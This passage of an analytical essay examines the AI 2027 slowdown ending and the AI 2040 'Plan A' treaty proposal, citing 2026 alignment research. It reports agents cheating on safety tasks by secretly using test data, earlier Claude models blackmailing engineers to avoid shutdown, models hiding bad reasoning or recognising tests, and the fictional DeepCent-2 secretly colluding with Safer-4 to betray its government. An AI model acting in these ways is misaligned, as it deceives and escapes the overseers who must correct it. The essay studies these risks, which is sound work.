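Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because their best method was picked from roughly 150 scored attempts. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not improve it after seeing a score. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 runs, for instance by secretly using test data, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

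This makes OpenBrain's speed more believable than it was in April 2025, at least for failures that a test can measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because good tests already existed. No such test exists for Safer-1's hidden goals, so OpenBrain relies on the model's written reasoning.

Harms approves of dropping neuralese, adding paraphrasers and leaving the reasoning untrained. But he argues that once people select hard for AIs that seem safe, they are using "The Most Forbidden Technique", his name for training an AI against the same signal that they use to catch it. OpenBrain never rewards nice thoughts directly, but it rejects versions whose thoughts look bad until it gets one whose thoughts look good. That version may be aligned, or it may just be better at hiding bad thoughts. A hidden test like the one Chen and colleagues used would help. OpenBrain could set aside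 one of its checks, such as the interpretability methods it recovered from Agent-4, and use it only on the finished model. The story doesn't mention OpenBrain doing this.

The training also has to work in situations it never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to keep themselves running. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives the main figures. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind the same examples reduced it to 3%. About three million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. Training on those scenarios improved the test score but not the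 results of separate audits. In a post also called *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone on this test, while Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each model on documents about its Spec before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which Spec the documents described. OpenBrain is looking for a method like this, which determines what the model learns from its training as well as how it behaves.

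A perfect score on a blackmail test means less, though, if the model can recognise the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning, added six days after publication, that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Researchers have found some training that carries over surprisingly well, but they can't yet rely on it, and OpenBrain needs it to work on a model that would have reason to fake the result.

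### Trusting one AI to check the next

From February 2028, people depend on Safer-2 to tell them what Safer-3 is thinking. OpenBrain tried something similar when it had Agent-3 supervise Agent-4. That failed partly because Agent-4's neuralese was as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's was to people. Safer-2 is better placed because it is aligned, so it would report what it found, and it is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. It may also have Agent-4's interpretability discoveries to work with. But Safer-3 is much smarter than Safer-2, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how Safer-2 reads its thoughts.

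Even an honest Safer-2 could wrongly conclude that Safer-3 is safe. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to check, so a safety assessment can look convincing and still contain a serious error that neither people nor AIs notice. The developers would then fail to align the next model while believing they had succeeded.

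Safer-2 may make such errors despite its general ability. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at making AI more powerful, because it has had less practice at it and alignment is harder to train for.

Errors also compound along the chain. Suppose OpenBrain has a 90% chance of being right about Safer-2, Safer-2 has a 90% chance of being right about Safer-3, and Safer-3 has a 90% chance of aligning Safer-4. If these chances are independent, all three steps succeed about 73% of the time. OpenBrain intends to keep repeating the process with more powerful models. Better AIs might make each step more reliable than the last, but only if the earlier steps succeeded.

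By April 2028 the alignment team can't keep up with almost a million AI researchers working at forty times human speed. The safety case for Safer-4 (the structured argument that it is safe) seems sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain would catch a hostile model, but both were "mostly written by the AIs". In the race ending, much the same evidence about Agent-5 turns out to be worthless.

The slowdown ending differs from the race ending because people could read Safer-2's reasoning and concluded that it was aligned. If they were wrong, they would have no reliable way to find out later. The team knows that it has only one chance to get this right, and some members beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

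## The bargain between the United States and China

In the spring of 2028, OpenBrain keeps building more powerful AIs because the United States has no agreement with China that would let the company stop. The two countries come closest to an agreement in December 2027, when OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs are about equally capable but OpenBrain has far more computing power. China fears that the Americans will soon be too far ahead to catch, so it wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses.

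In *AI 2027*, diplomats debate five options. The two countries could do nothing, go to war, pause AI development, merge their research into one international project, or set up an agency to inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Both governments have already worked on the technology a treaty would need. But neither wants to appear to give in, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, so they do nothing. The United States tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant location trackers.

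DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault, but with no treaty in place, it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government therefore orders it to find an alignment method that is quick and barely reduces performance. DeepCent has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August, and it picks a method that everyone in the room thinks will probably work. Its next model, DeepCent-2, is completely misaligned.

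In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 for advice. It describes three strategies: hold American AI back and let China overtake, race to crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. It adds that with more time it could reduce the remaining risk of losing control of its successors. The President chooses to race. He thinks China may not go to war, and that if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war turns nuclear. The American slowdown has lasted about four months, and China has never joined it.

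China makes a better offer in the race ending. Late in 2027 its leader, frightened by warnings from his own safety experts, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he sides with them. In both endings, the side that expects to win refuses a pause sought by the side that expects to lose. December 2027 in the slowdown ending looks like a better time for a deal because the two countries' AIs are level, but everyone can see that America's extra chips will soon put it ahead again.

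### Two treaties with the same design

The two countries hold a summit in June 2028. Some of the Americans wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, and the Chinese consult DeepCent-2 on laptops. The Americans say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the model's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed, using older Chinese models on their own computers. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks get no further.

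In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray the country for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 gets most of these resources because its side is stronger. For an extra few percent of them, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their agreement. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the public, they write a decoy treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, and the same chips enforce both agreements. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, starting with the most important, while inspectors check each side's progress. The inspectors don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on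 both sides run Consensus-1, a country would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other.

Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones assist a bloodless coup, which is followed by elections. Similar changes follow in other countries, which join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

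The race ending's 2029 treaty has the same form. Two superintelligences propose a joint successor, also named Consensus-1, and international monitors watch both countries install it. This time both AIs are misaligned, so their successor serves only them. Monitors in either ending could correctly report that the new chips run Consensus-1, but couldn't determine its goals.

The peace in the slowdown ending therefore depends on Safer-4 being aligned, and OpenBrain's researchers can't agree on whether it is. Even if it is, China's leaders lose power because they signed the treaty. A Chinese official who read *AI 2027* would have good reason to reject any treaty that an American AI helped write.

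### Four ways to check

People could make a treaty earlier, without superintelligence, if each country could tell whether the other was keeping it. In an appendix, *AI 2027* describes four ways to check this.

Intelligence agencies could use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs. This is the easiest method to defeat, because a country could train a model on a hidden, well-guarded server.

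Both sides could instead switch their AI chips off and let inspectors confirm it. This is the most reliable method because it is so simple, but it would leave an enormous amount of expensive equipment idle. Each side would also assume that the other had kept a few hidden clusters running. A cluster with 5% of the original computing power would need roughly 20 months to do what used to be one month's research. Kokotajlo and colleagues think hidden research at this pace might be fine for a while, but that in the long run the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling and spying.

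A third method keeps the chips running and monitors them. Each country registers its advanced chips with the other and seals each one in a secure box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. Someone could tamper with the box, so both countries would have to help design the devices, supervise their installation and allow regular inspections. Small secret data centres matter less than under a shutdown, because the large legal ones are still doing research with far more computing power and would stay ahead even if they started with safer, weaker models. In the story, though, much of the confidence that this would work comes from the AIs that propose it.

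The last method is to ask officials whether their country is cheating and use an AI lie detector on the answers. Today's lie detectors don't work well. Research by superhuman AI might improve them, but politicians would be reluctant to adopt a machine that stopped them from lying.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. The plan centers on a treaty that people make before superintelligence exists. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

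*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, describes the terms. In 2029 the American president proposes to end the race, and China accepts. Companies that own or supply large data centres declare their purchases and sales, analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, but people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined.

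Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow it down whenever they need to be sure it is safe. Developers publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that rivals and outside auditors can spot dangers or hidden loyalties. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Progress also has to be reversible, so it comes mainly from bigger data centres, which people can switch off. Much less comes from better algorithms, because nobody can take them back once they leak. AIs reach the level of top human experts in 2035 and then stop improving for several years while alignment research catches up.

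To discourage cheating, each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they gained from it, ideally without deaths. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the United States slows down alone and merges its companies into one. Its AI makes the treaty after becoming too clever for people to check.

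*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains why the delay lasts only about a decade. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades but ended in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also use hidden chips to build a dangerous military AI, which the paper calculates would take more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might be doing it.

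Lifland compared Plan A with several rival plans in a supplement, and the table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them. "Time available" is the time between the first AI that can automate coding and the first that could take over the world. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | Time available | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
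|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. All five authors consider the race most likely. They also discuss Plan S, an indefinite halt, which they think might be better than Plan A but expect to break down sooner.

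Plan C is the closest to the slowdown ending, and *AI 2040* refers readers to that ending for the rest of the story. The timing also matches, since *AI 2027* takes 13 months to get from Agent-3, its first superhuman coder, to Safer-4. *AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan" because a few months aren't enough for small, rushed safety teams. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts it at about 20%.

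### Would either government sign?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract Beijing would put Washington off. Those terms would give China access to American algorithms and its companies time to catch up. If the United States kept a decisive advantage instead, China would see the deal as containment.

The plan would give the United States 35% of computing power, China 20% and everyone else 45%. In *AI 2027* the United States has about 70% in late 2027 and DeepCent about 10%, so from a similar starting point America's share would halve and China's would roughly double, though China would still have much less than the United States. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks China might accept equality but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another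 can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada on the grounds that it is a soft target.

Alexander makes a fairly strong case that China would sign. China shares many of America's worries about AI, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would be an improvement. He gives much less reason to think the United States would sign, because the scenario assumes that America makes good decisions while everyone else behaves naturally. In a reply that Mowshowitz takes from Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen.

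Alexander and Mowshowitz expect a crisis to change what is politically possible. Mowshowitz points to the pandemic, when governments adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that had seemed unthinkable weeks before. But a crisis can push a government to act without leading it to cooperate with other governments. In *AI 2027*, the leak about Agent-4 causes such a crisis, and foreign leaders, including China's, demand a pause, but two months later the diplomats still haven't agreed on anything.

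Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about the danger could settle in advance what would change their minds. If enough alarming things happened, such as unemployment above 25%, sceptics would become more open to a pause. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already disregarded many things they once considered red lines.

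### Cheating and collapse

Hiding chips is the most obvious way to cheat. Alexander says Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be traced, mostly because sales records exist and large data centres are hard to hide. The rest would be too few to win a race within a decade. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

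A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong worried more about algorithms, because a sufficiently efficient one could produce a superintelligence on modest hardware, and Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. Someone replied that Plan A already tries seriously to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

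That last point is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't make Plan A work. The calculation that hidden chips would take over a decade to become dangerous depends on how much a cheater can do with each chip. One published breakthrough could suddenly make the treaty's safety margin much smaller, and inspectors counting chips would see no change.

The treaty could also collapse because its members disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan is only half a deal, with plenty of detail about monitoring computers but no real procedures for making decisions. The two countries are supposed to raise the limit on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. If American regulators thought a new model was safe and Chinese regulators didn't, there would be no global regulator to settle the dispute, because under the plan each country regulates its own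 companies.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects that people and AIs working together on alignment would reach wrong answers, and that people would ignore any warning to stop. He still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt development altogether, which he believes has a chance of working.

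### Inspectors instead of new technology

Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments needn't wait for it. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, able to read but not change internal messages, code and records of computer use. Much of this monitoring already exists, because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could also question staff, check which jobs use the most computing power and limit how long AIs work without supervision.

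The obvious objection is that China would learn American trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that many of these secrets already leak or are easy for a state to steal. They compare the inspectors they propose to the Russians and Americans who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

But an inspector who reads a company's code learns a lot more than one who counts warheads. An inspector could see the whole research programme, while a spy may get only fragments and has to guess the rest. In the Plan C scenario, the talks fail because the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Choussat and Khoja make a good case that the technology isn't the obstacle, but their proposal asks for even more access than Washington refuses in that scenario.

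It would also work much better before AIs take over the research. By April 2028 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own staff can't keep up with their AI researchers, and foreign inspectors would have even less chance. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use trusted AIs to search the records, but both countries would then have to agree on which AIs to trust, and the talks of June 2028 break down over that question.

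Governments were discussing much smaller measures in 2026. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure over lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. They adopted nine declarations, including one on making the internet safer for children. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that the leaders' texts didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's framework for reporting on AI, which had been updated only a month before. Even a much bolder summit would have left out China, which isn't a member of the G7.

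The AI Futures Project has become more open to starting a slowdown without China. In August 2026 it wrote that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek an international agreement afterwards. It argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer advanced American models and algorithms to copy.

In September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that, by some estimates, leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to something like 10% would slow the race significantly. If research speed is proportional to computing power, a rule of thumb in *AI 2027*, the cut would slow American research about fivefold. The United States could make the cut without China's consent, but China wouldn't have to slow down by the same amount.
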